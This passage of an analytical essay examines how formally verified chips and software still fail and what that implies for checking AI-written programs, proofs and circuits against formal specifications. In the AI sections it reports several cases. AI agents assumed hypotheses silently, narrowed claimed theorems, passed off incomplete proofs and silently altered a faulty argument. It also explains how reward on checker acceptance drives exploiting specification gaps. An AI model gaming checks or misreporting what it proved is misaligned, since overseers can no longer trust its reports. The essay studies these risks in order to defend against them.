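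The proofs also aren't independent, because microinstructions share circuits and engineers reuse parts of specifications. The mistake about the rounding flag affected packed operations, which process several numbers at once, so it may have made the specifications of many microinstructions wrong. The three escapes therefore don't imply that a later processor with 5,000 microinstructions would have five or six.

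### Three out of five

Three of the five misses were specification errors. Specifications may therefore be the main weakness of formal verification, but five cases are too few to establish this.

Suppose each miss has the same probability *p* of being a specification error, independently of the others. An exact 95 percent confidence interval contains every value of *p* that would make the observed result reasonably likely. At its lower end, three or more specification errors out of five would have a probability of only 2.5 percent:

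10*p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + 5*p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>5</sup> = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.15.

At the upper end, three or fewer would have a probability of 2.5 percent:

1 − 5*p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*) − *p*<sup>5</sup> = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.95.

Specification errors could therefore make up from 15 to 95 percent of such misses. Narrowing this interval to about ten percentage points on either side would take a sample of roughly 90 misses.

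Even this wide interval is too narrow, because all five misses come from one team working on one cluster. The classification is also debatable, since the segment-fault bug came from a faulty protocol between two clusters and could be counted as an interaction failure rather than a specification error. That would leave two specification errors out of five, with an interval of 5 to 85 percent.

None of the five misses occurred because the tool had proved a false statement, but by the same calculation, the 95 percent interval for the share of misses with that cause extends from zero to 52 percent. There are good reasons to think such tool errors are rare, including the mathematics behind the tools and their years of use, but these five cases add little evidence.

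### Estimating the bugs that nobody has found

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, could in principle estimate how many bugs remain in a processor. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and fish again. If 40 percent of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about 40 percent of all the fish.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Simulation finds 60 bugs in a block, formal verification finds 40, and 24 of these are the same bugs. Formal verification has thus found 24 of the 60 bugs that simulation found, or 40 percent. If it has also found 40 percent of all the bugs, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. In general, if the methods find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> bugs and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

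*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*.

Together the two methods have found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different bugs, so about 24 remain.

The formula assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that formal verification is equally likely to find a bug whether or not simulation finds it. This is usually false because some bugs are easier to find than others by any method. Suppose a block has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and each method has a 90 percent chance of finding any given easy bug and a 10 percent chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each method finds 50 bugs, 41 of which the other also finds. The formula gives a total of 2,500 / 41, or about 61. The methods have found 59 different bugs between them, so only about two seem to remain, but the actual number remaining is 41.

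The formula overestimates the total if the two methods tend to find different bugs. The HardFails study allows a rough test, because the researchers had a list of 31 known bugs. The competing teams found 19 of them, formal verification found 15, and both found eight, which gives an estimate of 36. Together they had found 26 different bugs, so the formula predicts ten more, but only five were left on the list. According to the study's text, however, the teams also found two more of the bugs that formal verification found. With these included, the estimate is 31.5, close to the actual 31. The estimate isn't very reliable, since it changes this much when two bugs are credited differently.

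The method is also hard to apply to a commercial processor because engineers repair a bug soon after finding it, so no other bug-finding method can detect it. For the Pentium 4, Intel's counts of bugs found by simulation, by code reading, and by formal verification and other sources add up to exactly 7,855, so Intel credited each bug to only one method. This leaves the overlap *m* unknown. To measure it, engineers would have to run both methods on the same version of the design and postpone all repairs until both had finished.

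The formula also leaves out any bug that neither method can find, such as one caused by a mistake that the simulation model and the formal specification share.

### Why longer lists don't mean worse verification

Many things besides formal verification affect the length of an errata list. Comparing lengths is easier than calculating an escape rate, but it cannot by itself show whether more formal verification leads to fewer entries.

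Duplicates can badly distort a comparison. Intel appeared to have 4.1 times as many errata as AMD before *RemembERR* removed duplicates, and 1.9 times as many afterwards. Products also differ in age and sales. Suppose a bug strikes a given machine once in 10,000 years on average. It will appear about once a decade across 1,000 machines, but almost three times a day across ten million. A popular processor may therefore have a longer errata list than an equally buggy one that few people bought.

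Disclosure policy can affect errata counts even more. Gwennap reported that Intel published its Pentium Pro errata almost immediately and updated its Pentium list every month, while its main competitors hid their problems. A count of published errata would have made the most open company's processors look the worst. Vendors that delete old entries also appear to have fewer bugs than vendors that keep them.

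A simple count of errata gives equal weight to a USB controller that sends 15 signal bursts instead of 16 and an instruction that freezes the whole machine. Counting only severe errata would make the rate depend partly on the available workarounds, because vendors' severity ratings reflect those as well as the original mistake.

When designs are reused, it is unclear which project a bug should count against. Some bugs in *RemembERR* survived 11 generations. Counting such a bug 11 times would attribute the first team's mistake to ten later teams, but counting it once would ignore that none of those teams removed it.

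The choice of what to prove may be the most misleading factor. Intel and IBM both concentrated their proofs on parts that had caused trouble in earlier processors. Suppose a risky block has five errata but would have had 20 without proof, while a simple, unproved block has three. Comparing the two blocks would make proof look harmful, although it prevented 15 errata.

### What the industry survey adds

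Siemens, which sells verification software, has surveyed chip engineers with Wilson Research Group since 2007. The survey measures first-silicon success, meaning that a chip needs no further revision before production. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 percent of participants working on chips other than FPGAs (chips that users can reprogram) reported such success, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), from Siemens' training site, counts 320 such participants out of 604. If all 320 answered the question and were a random sample, the margin of error would put the true rate between about 3 and 8 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

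Siemens had reported 24 percent for 2022 and a historical average of about 30 percent. These older figures aren't directly comparable. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says the survey recruited through industry lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024, but the Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says the 2024 sample was drawn from industry lists. The 2024 report also says that Siemens designed the questions and analysed the answers, while Wilson Research Group carried out the survey. Siemens has a commercial interest in showing that verification is getting harder, although it left its account team's customer list out of the 2024 sample to reduce bias.

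First-silicon success is not an escape rate, because a single serious bug is enough to make a project fail. Suppose every bug has a 1 percent chance of escaping and forcing a revision. A project that starts with 200 bugs then has a

0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 13%

chance of success on first silicon, while one that starts with 300 has a chance of about 5 percent. A fall like the one between 2024 and 2026 could therefore occur without any decline in verification, simply because designs contained half as many bugs again. The same caution applies to the FPGA figures. In Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), 87 percent of projects had non-trivial bugs that escaped into production, but this is a share of projects, not of bugs.

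Siemens found that logic and functional errors were still a major cause of revisions in 2026, along with problems in firmware, power, timing, safety and security. *Verification is eating the schedule*, a blog post by Sigasi, another software vendor, cites growth rates from the 2024 survey of about 5.8 percent a year in the use of formal property checking and 8.7 percent in the use of automatic formal tools, which need less expertise.

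In these surveys, the use of formal tools has grown over time while first-silicon success has fallen. But Clarke reported in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that in 2024 the projects using formal verification and other advanced methods needed fewer revisions. Neither correlation establishes the effect of formal verification. Designs have become more complex over the same years, which could explain the first, and companies that can afford formal experts probably also have better engineers and do more simulation, which could explain the second. Siemens warns that the 2026 study does not establish the cause of the decline.

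### The execution cluster and its neighbours

The best available comparison is still between the clusters of the Core i7, where the execution cluster had the fewest silicon escapes. All the clusters went through the same post-silicon tests. Intel's engineers also counted the escapes before the product was ready for sale, so differences in age, sales and disclosure policy don't affect the count.

Chance could still explain why the execution cluster had the fewest escapes. An Intel core of this type has four clusters: one fetches and decodes instructions, one schedules them, one executes them and one handles memory. If all four were equally prone to escapes, the execution cluster would have the fewest about one time in four.

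How much the result means also depends on the other clusters' escape counts, which are unpublished. If two clusters are equally prone to escapes, each escape is equally likely to come from either one, so a difference between three escapes and four would be unremarkable. By the usual 5 percent standard, another cluster would need at least 12 escapes for its count to be statistically significantly different from three.

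Intel could make the comparison more informative by publishing the same counts for earlier processors. If the execution cluster already had the fewest escapes when engineers relied mainly on simulation, its position on the Core i7 would be weak evidence that proof reduced escapes. If it had moved from the middle to the lowest place while the other clusters stayed where they were, proof would be a much more likely explanation.

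The existing evidence makes it unlikely that proof was a poor substitute for simulation. On the Pentium 4, simulating the six clusters separately exposed 3,411 bugs, an average of about 570 per cluster. If the Core i7's execution cluster had contained that many and the proofs had missed one in ten, about 57 would have remained to be found in full-chip tests or in silicon, but Kaivola and colleagues reported only five. The cluster may have contained far fewer bugs, because the Core i7 team reused earlier designs and still ran basic simulations. If there were only 100 to find, five misses would be 5 percent. These rough figures fit the team's more modest claim that proof was at least comparable to testing, but they don't show how many escapes, if any, proof prevented.

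## What the record implies for AI outputs checked against a formal specification

An AI system writes a program, a mathematical proof or a circuit, and a checker accepts the result only if it meets a formal specification. Advocates hope this will let people trust the output without trusting the AI. For programs, the checker might be the verifier of the Dafny programming language, which compares code with conditions written next to it. For mathematics, it is often the kernel of the Lean language, a small program that checks every step of a proof. Circuits go through the formal tools chipmakers already use.

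Errata lists cannot provide an error rate for checking AI outputs against a formal specification, since they cannot provide one even for the formal verification of chips. But most of the ways a faulty processor design can pass a proof also apply to AI outputs.

### How each escape route carries over

The proof missed the outdated rounding flag on Intel's Core i7 because the RTL and the specification contained the same mistake. An AI system that reads a program before writing its specification can likewise copy the program's mistake into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models wrote specifications for faulty programs. The verifier rejected the faulty programs far more often than it accepted them. When it accepted one, the specification had more often followed the program's mistake than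 only omitted a requirement. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 17 against 12 in one part of the study and 21 against 13 in another.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give a small example of a missing property. An AI system has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A function that always returns 0 passes, even though the largest number in the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. The specification should have required

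*result* ∈ *list*, and *x* ≤ *result* for every *x* in *list*.

False assumptions enter when an AI system makes its own task easier. Suppose a theorem depends on a bound that is hard to prove. If the system takes the bound as a hypothesis, the kernel accepts the easier proof, but the theorem now covers only cases in which the bound holds. *KAPPA* (2026), which describes a system that uses Lean to check the proofs in statistics papers, reports this problem in a single AI agent given the same papers for comparison. The agent assumed inputs without saying so, and the statements it reported as proved were narrower than those in the papers.

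An AI system can also present an unfinished proof as finished. Proof languages usually let an author mark a step as missing and carry on, so a file can compile even though its proof is incomplete. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes AI agents that write proofs about real-time scheduling. An agent's claim that a proof is complete isn't accepted, nor is a successful compilation, because the agent may have cheated, so a separate audit searches each file for forbidden commands.

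Physical faults matter more for some outputs than for others. A payroll program with a complete proof still gives wrong sums on a processor with a broken wire in its adder. An AI-designed circuit may fail in the cold, because a proof about its RTL leaves out temperature and voltage. A theorem doesn't run on hardware, but its proof checker does, so a defective chip could in principle make the checker accept a false proof. However, anyone can repeat the check on another machine.

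### Where verified software failed

Software that people wrote and proved correct before AI could do so has its own record of bugs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers. For more than eight months, the researchers read the code, disturbed the network and the file system with random faults, and looked for bugs they knew from other systems. They found 16:

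| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | After a signal from the operating system, IronFleet's tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar example repeated the condition of the branch it stood in, so it could never fail |
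| Proved protocols | 0 | – |

The count of zero protocol bugs is impressive because these protocols are known to be hard to implement, and mature systems without proofs had many such bugs. That count depends partly on how the researchers classified one crash. Code that a tool had generated from Verdi's verified code ran out of stack memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's results but not its memory use, and Fonseca and colleagues counted the bug under the shim layer instead of the protocol.

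Verification tools can also have bugs that matter, although none of the Core i7 misses was a tool error. Two of the three tool bugs in this study could have let incorrect programs through.

IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once. This gap did no harm because the programmers had built the feature anyway. When the researchers switched it off by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of consistency didn't include this guarantee. An AI system that writes only what the checker requires might leave the feature out.

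In a message to a mailing list on system safety (*Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*), Jones (2017) objected to the comparison with unverified systems. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Neither the study nor Intel's figures for the Core i7 can show this.

Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, are easier to compare because the same tests run on all of them. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) introduced Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. In three years, its developers reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The compilers tested included CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. CompCert's mistranslations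 came from parts the proof did not cover, such as the front end, which interprets the C text.

CompCert showed no bugs in the middle of the compiler, where the other compilers all had them. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes a passage from the Csmith paper saying that, by early 2011, about six years of processor time had revealed no mistranslation in CompCert's development version. Ordinary compilers later improved. One of Csmith's developers ran a million random programs through newer versions of CompCert and two unproved compilers, GCC and Clang, and found no errors. Random tests on that scale no longer show an advantage for proof, although they cannot rule out rarer bugs in GCC and Clang.

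### A high acceptance rate for AI-written code

For AI-written programs, the share that a verifier accepts can be a very misleading number. Vempaty and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming exercises by a published method in which the model first writes a Dafny version. A Dafny program states what its result must satisfy in an "ensures" clause. Without such a clause, the verifier still checks other things, for instance that the program terminates, but it doesn't check that the answer is right. These are the results for three sets of exercises, with ten attempts at each exercise:

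| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any ensures clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs whose ensures clause refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, almost every program passed, but almost none contained a proved statement about its result. The prompt's own example had no ensures clause, only test cases that Dafny assumes during the proof and checks when the program runs, so the AI wasn't exploiting a loophole. The last row is too strict as a measure of quality, because a good condition fails if the programmer writes it out in the ensures clause instead of referring to the specification. The row above it is more reliable, and it implies that roughly nine out of ten or more of the accepted programs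 had no proved condition on their output.

The same researchers built VCG, a system of seven cooperating AI agents that rejects any program whose ensures clauses don't refer to the specification. But 11.5 percent of the programs it passed failed hidden tests on one set of Rust exercises, and 14.8 percent failed on another. The most likely reason is that the specifications, which an AI agent also wrote, permitted wrong answers. Mistakes in the hidden tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could explain some of the failures.

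These figures describe one system on short exercises and don't apply to programs for which people write the specification. Nobody has published comparable figures for a processor.

### Searching for whatever the checker accepts

An AI system that tries again after every rejection can end up in a gap in the specification without aiming for it. Let *g* be the probability that an attempt is correct, and *b* the probability that it is wrong but the checker accepts it. The checker rejects all other attempts, so the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

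*b* / (*g* + *b*).

Suppose *b* is 0.1 percent. If a careful designer gets 90 percent of attempts right, about 0.1 percent of the accepted designs are wrong. With the same specification and checker, if an AI system works on a problem so hard that it gets only 1 percent of attempts right, about 9 percent of its accepted answers are wrong. Training could increase this share further if developers reward the system whenever the checker accepts its output, because the system then learns to raise *g* + *b*, and exploiting a gap may be easier than solving the problem.

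VCG's developers found something similar in an early version of their system. In about 27 percent of the components that Dafny had accepted, the proof made no reference to the specification, although this is a rough figure from an internal audit. In one component, the specification defined the correct answer, but the ensures clause required only a result of at least zero, so Dafny accepted a program that incorrectly returned 0.

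An AI is less likely to prove the wrong claim if people settle what the claim is before it starts. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Bastounis et al., 2026) recommends writing down the claim in its author's own words and forbidding the AI to make certain changes without a person's approval. An AI can also expose a bad specification by searching for easy solutions. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), an AI system looked for a simpler proof of each formal statement, or a disproof. If it finds a three-line proof of a theorem that took experts years, the formal statement probably doesn't match the original.

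Chips also have safeguards besides the proof. On the Core i7, these caught all five bugs that the proofs had missed. VCG's hidden tests likewise caught failures that the proofs alone would never have revealed. A program is much easier to test than a processor because it runs at full speed from the first day, and its owner can often replace it within hours. These advantages disappear if people skip the tests because a proof exists, or if the program's first mistake is irreversible.

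AI-designed circuits would need simulation and silicon testing like any others, and AI can strengthen that testing. In *ISAAC*, language models write test programs based on earlier processor bugs. The tests exposed several previously unknown bugs in a processor design that had already been through multiple successful tape-outs. This use requires less trust in the AI than letting it write a specification, because an engineer can investigate every mismatch between the processor and the reference model. A badly chosen test wastes time or misses a bug, but it can't cause a faulty design to be proved correct.

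### Short statements that rest on long definitions

A theorem is often much easier to specify than a processor. Arm's architecture manuals fill thousands of pages, but a person can read most theorem statements in minutes. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that reviewers can leave the individual steps to the kernel once they have confirmed that the Lean statement matches the intended claim.

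In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from an internal model, each with a complete Lean proof. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much a reviewer would still have to read. The proofs totaled 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, about 0.26 percent as much.

The statements are harder to review than their length suggests, because they contain 218 new definitions. Many mathematicians have examined the definitions in Lean's shared library, but not these. For example, a result about the difficulty of a lattice problem includes its own definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. If one of those definitions is wrong, the proof is still valid, but it proves a different result from the one intended.

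Even a careful team can get a statement slightly wrong. A well-known project produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. For a packing *P* inside a ball of radius *r*, the intended statement was

∃*c* ∀*P* ∀*r*: *density*(*P*, *r*) ≤ π/√18 + *c*/*r*,

with one constant *c* for all packings. According to a criticism that Kallel and El Louadi cite, the project established only

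∀*P* ∃*c* ∀*r*: *density*(*P*, *r*) ≤ π/√18 + *c*/*r*,

which allows a different constant for each packing. The extra term still disappears for any one packing as the ball grows, so the limit is right. But the weaker version gives no single bound for all packings in a ball of a given size.

One of OpenAI's August results, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was still in dispute four weeks after publication. The conjecture concerns infinite groups that meet certain conditions, and a critic argued that OpenAI's groups fail one of them. Kallel and El Louadi found, however, that the formal statement includes this condition and defines it in the standard way. They still treat the case as a kind of mismatch that nobody can resolve by reading the statement alone. That seems wrong, because if the definition is correct, Lean's kernel has already checked that the groups satisfy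 it. Only the definitions can still be wrong. The file contains 22 of them, and few people know both the mathematics and Lean well enough to judge them.

OpenAI described the August proofs in their metadata as reviewed by an AI agent. People did more of the checking in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026). AI agents wrote all the Lean code for that theorem, but the human team and one of the original paper's authors checked the main statement and every definition it depends on.

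Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can take over this task, even in principle, because a machine needs a formal version of an informal question before it can compare the question with a formal statement, and somebody then has to check that version. Their argument means that a human must make the final judgement, but machines can still find many mismatches before then. In *AIProver* (2026), an AI agent compares the English theorem with the Lean statement clause by clause, then looks for hypotheses that appear only in the Lean version.

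### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest are like the parts of a processor that nobody has formally verified, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors.

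The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. Lean's kernel rejects an argument broken by a sign error, so the three withdrawn claims either had no complete Lean proof or had one for a different statement.

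The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the total, but this is not an error rate because it includes only problems that came to light almost immediately. A single mistake accounts for three of the 17. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but with errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority of the manuscripts, which have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

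A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the manuscript published with it is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial

*p*(*x*) = *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1,

which is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. At *x* = 0 this product is −1, although *p*(0) is 1. Asked to turn the argument into Lean, ChatGPT silently used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. The theorem is true, but the argument that ChatGPT was supposed to check is still wrong.

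Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. To bound *m* derivatives of one function, the manuscript uses *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the Lean version needs *m* + 5 and so proves a weaker estimate. They don't claim that the manuscript is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem. The difference matters to mathematicians who want to use the stronger estimate in their own work. A mismatch like this would be more serious in a program or a circuit, because users would be running a different version from the one with the proof.

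### What 100 faultless outputs establish

Reviewers who can't check every AI-written specification can check a random sample. Suppose they examine 100 outputs and find no specification fault. If a share *p* of all outputs had such a fault, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. This chance falls to 5 percent when

(1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 2.95%.

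The reviewers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below about 3 percent. This follows from the rule of three, under which the limit for *n* faultless outputs is roughly 3/*n*. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 faultless outputs.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every fault and that the outputs are independent. If reviewers notice only half the faults, the limit rises to about 6 percent. The outputs would not be independent if, for example, they were 100 theorems in ten groups of ten and each group shared its definitions, because one wrong definition could spoil all ten theorems in a group. In the worst case, the sample would count as only ten independent outputs, and the limit would be 26 percent. OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts are a small example of one mistake spreading this way.

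The limit applies only to outputs from the same model as the sample, on similar problems, with the same method of writing specifications and the same number of retries. In the earlier example with *g* and *b*, 0.1 percent of accepted outputs were wrong when most attempts succeeded, and 9 percent when the problem was hard. A sample of 100 from the easy problems would contain no fault about nine times out of ten. If reviewers then applied the 3 percent limit to the hard problems, the actual error rate would be three times the limit.

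OpenAI's October release meets some of these conditions. The company used one fixed procedure for most of the results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. But it gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A random sample of the 722 manuscripts could be used to bound the fault rate among them, but not among the model's other answers.

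### The debate over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to apply proof to the behaviour of AI systems, not just to what the systems write. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes combining three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model.

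The main argument for checking AI outputs against a formal specification is that a proof covers every situation in the model, whereas tests cover only selected ones. People also don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, so even an untrustworthy AI could write it. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the systems they examined, which is good evidence that proof works where it applies. AI may also remove the old objection that proofs take too much work. OpenAI needed 17 hours to formalize and check its Navier–Stokes result, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, while Intel's proofs for the Core i7's execution cluster took about twenty person-years. The two tasks are very different, but the work required has probably fallen.

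Sceptics can reply that making proofs easier to produce doesn't make specifications easier to write. Even Intel's engineers, who could consult a detailed manual, made mistakes in the Core i7's formal specification. No comparable manual defines safe behaviour for an AI system that deals with people, markets or other software.

A deeper objection to relying on a world model is the philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 argument that a proof connects formal objects with each other and can't establish that any of them matches a physical machine. The ageing of Intel's Raptor Lake processors is an example, because no proof about voltage requests could have shown that the chosen limit was safe. The same gap exists in biology, where *Designability of RNA Targets with Up to Two Length-2 Helices* (2026) contains an AI-assisted Lean proof about a mathematical model of RNA and a warning that the proof doesn't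 establish biological relevance.

Supporters can answer that testing also relies on a model of the world, because somebody has to decide that the test conditions resemble real use. In a proof, the assumptions at least have to be written down, so others can monitor them, as Intel did in simulation on the Core i7. An AI system could run similar checks while it operates and hand control to a person or a simpler program when one fails. These checks would catch failures of assumptions that somebody had written down and could measure, but not effects that the world model left out entirely.

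If an AI system controls an insulin pump, engineers could prove that it never delivers more than a fixed dose per hour. A doctor can review that property, and the proof needs only a model of the pump and its software. Proving that the patient's blood sugar stays within safe limits would also require a model of the patient's body, meals and exercise, and the assumption that the glucose sensor works. If the sensor slips off, the second proof no longer applies, but the dose limit still holds. The limit doesn't make the pump safe by itself, since a dose below it can be dangerous for a patient who hasn't eaten.

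The hardware evidence supports proofs of properties like the dose limit more than proofs about the patient. The central security rule of the CHERIoT-Ibex processor is also short and concerns only the machine's own state, and checking the design against it exposed four bugs.
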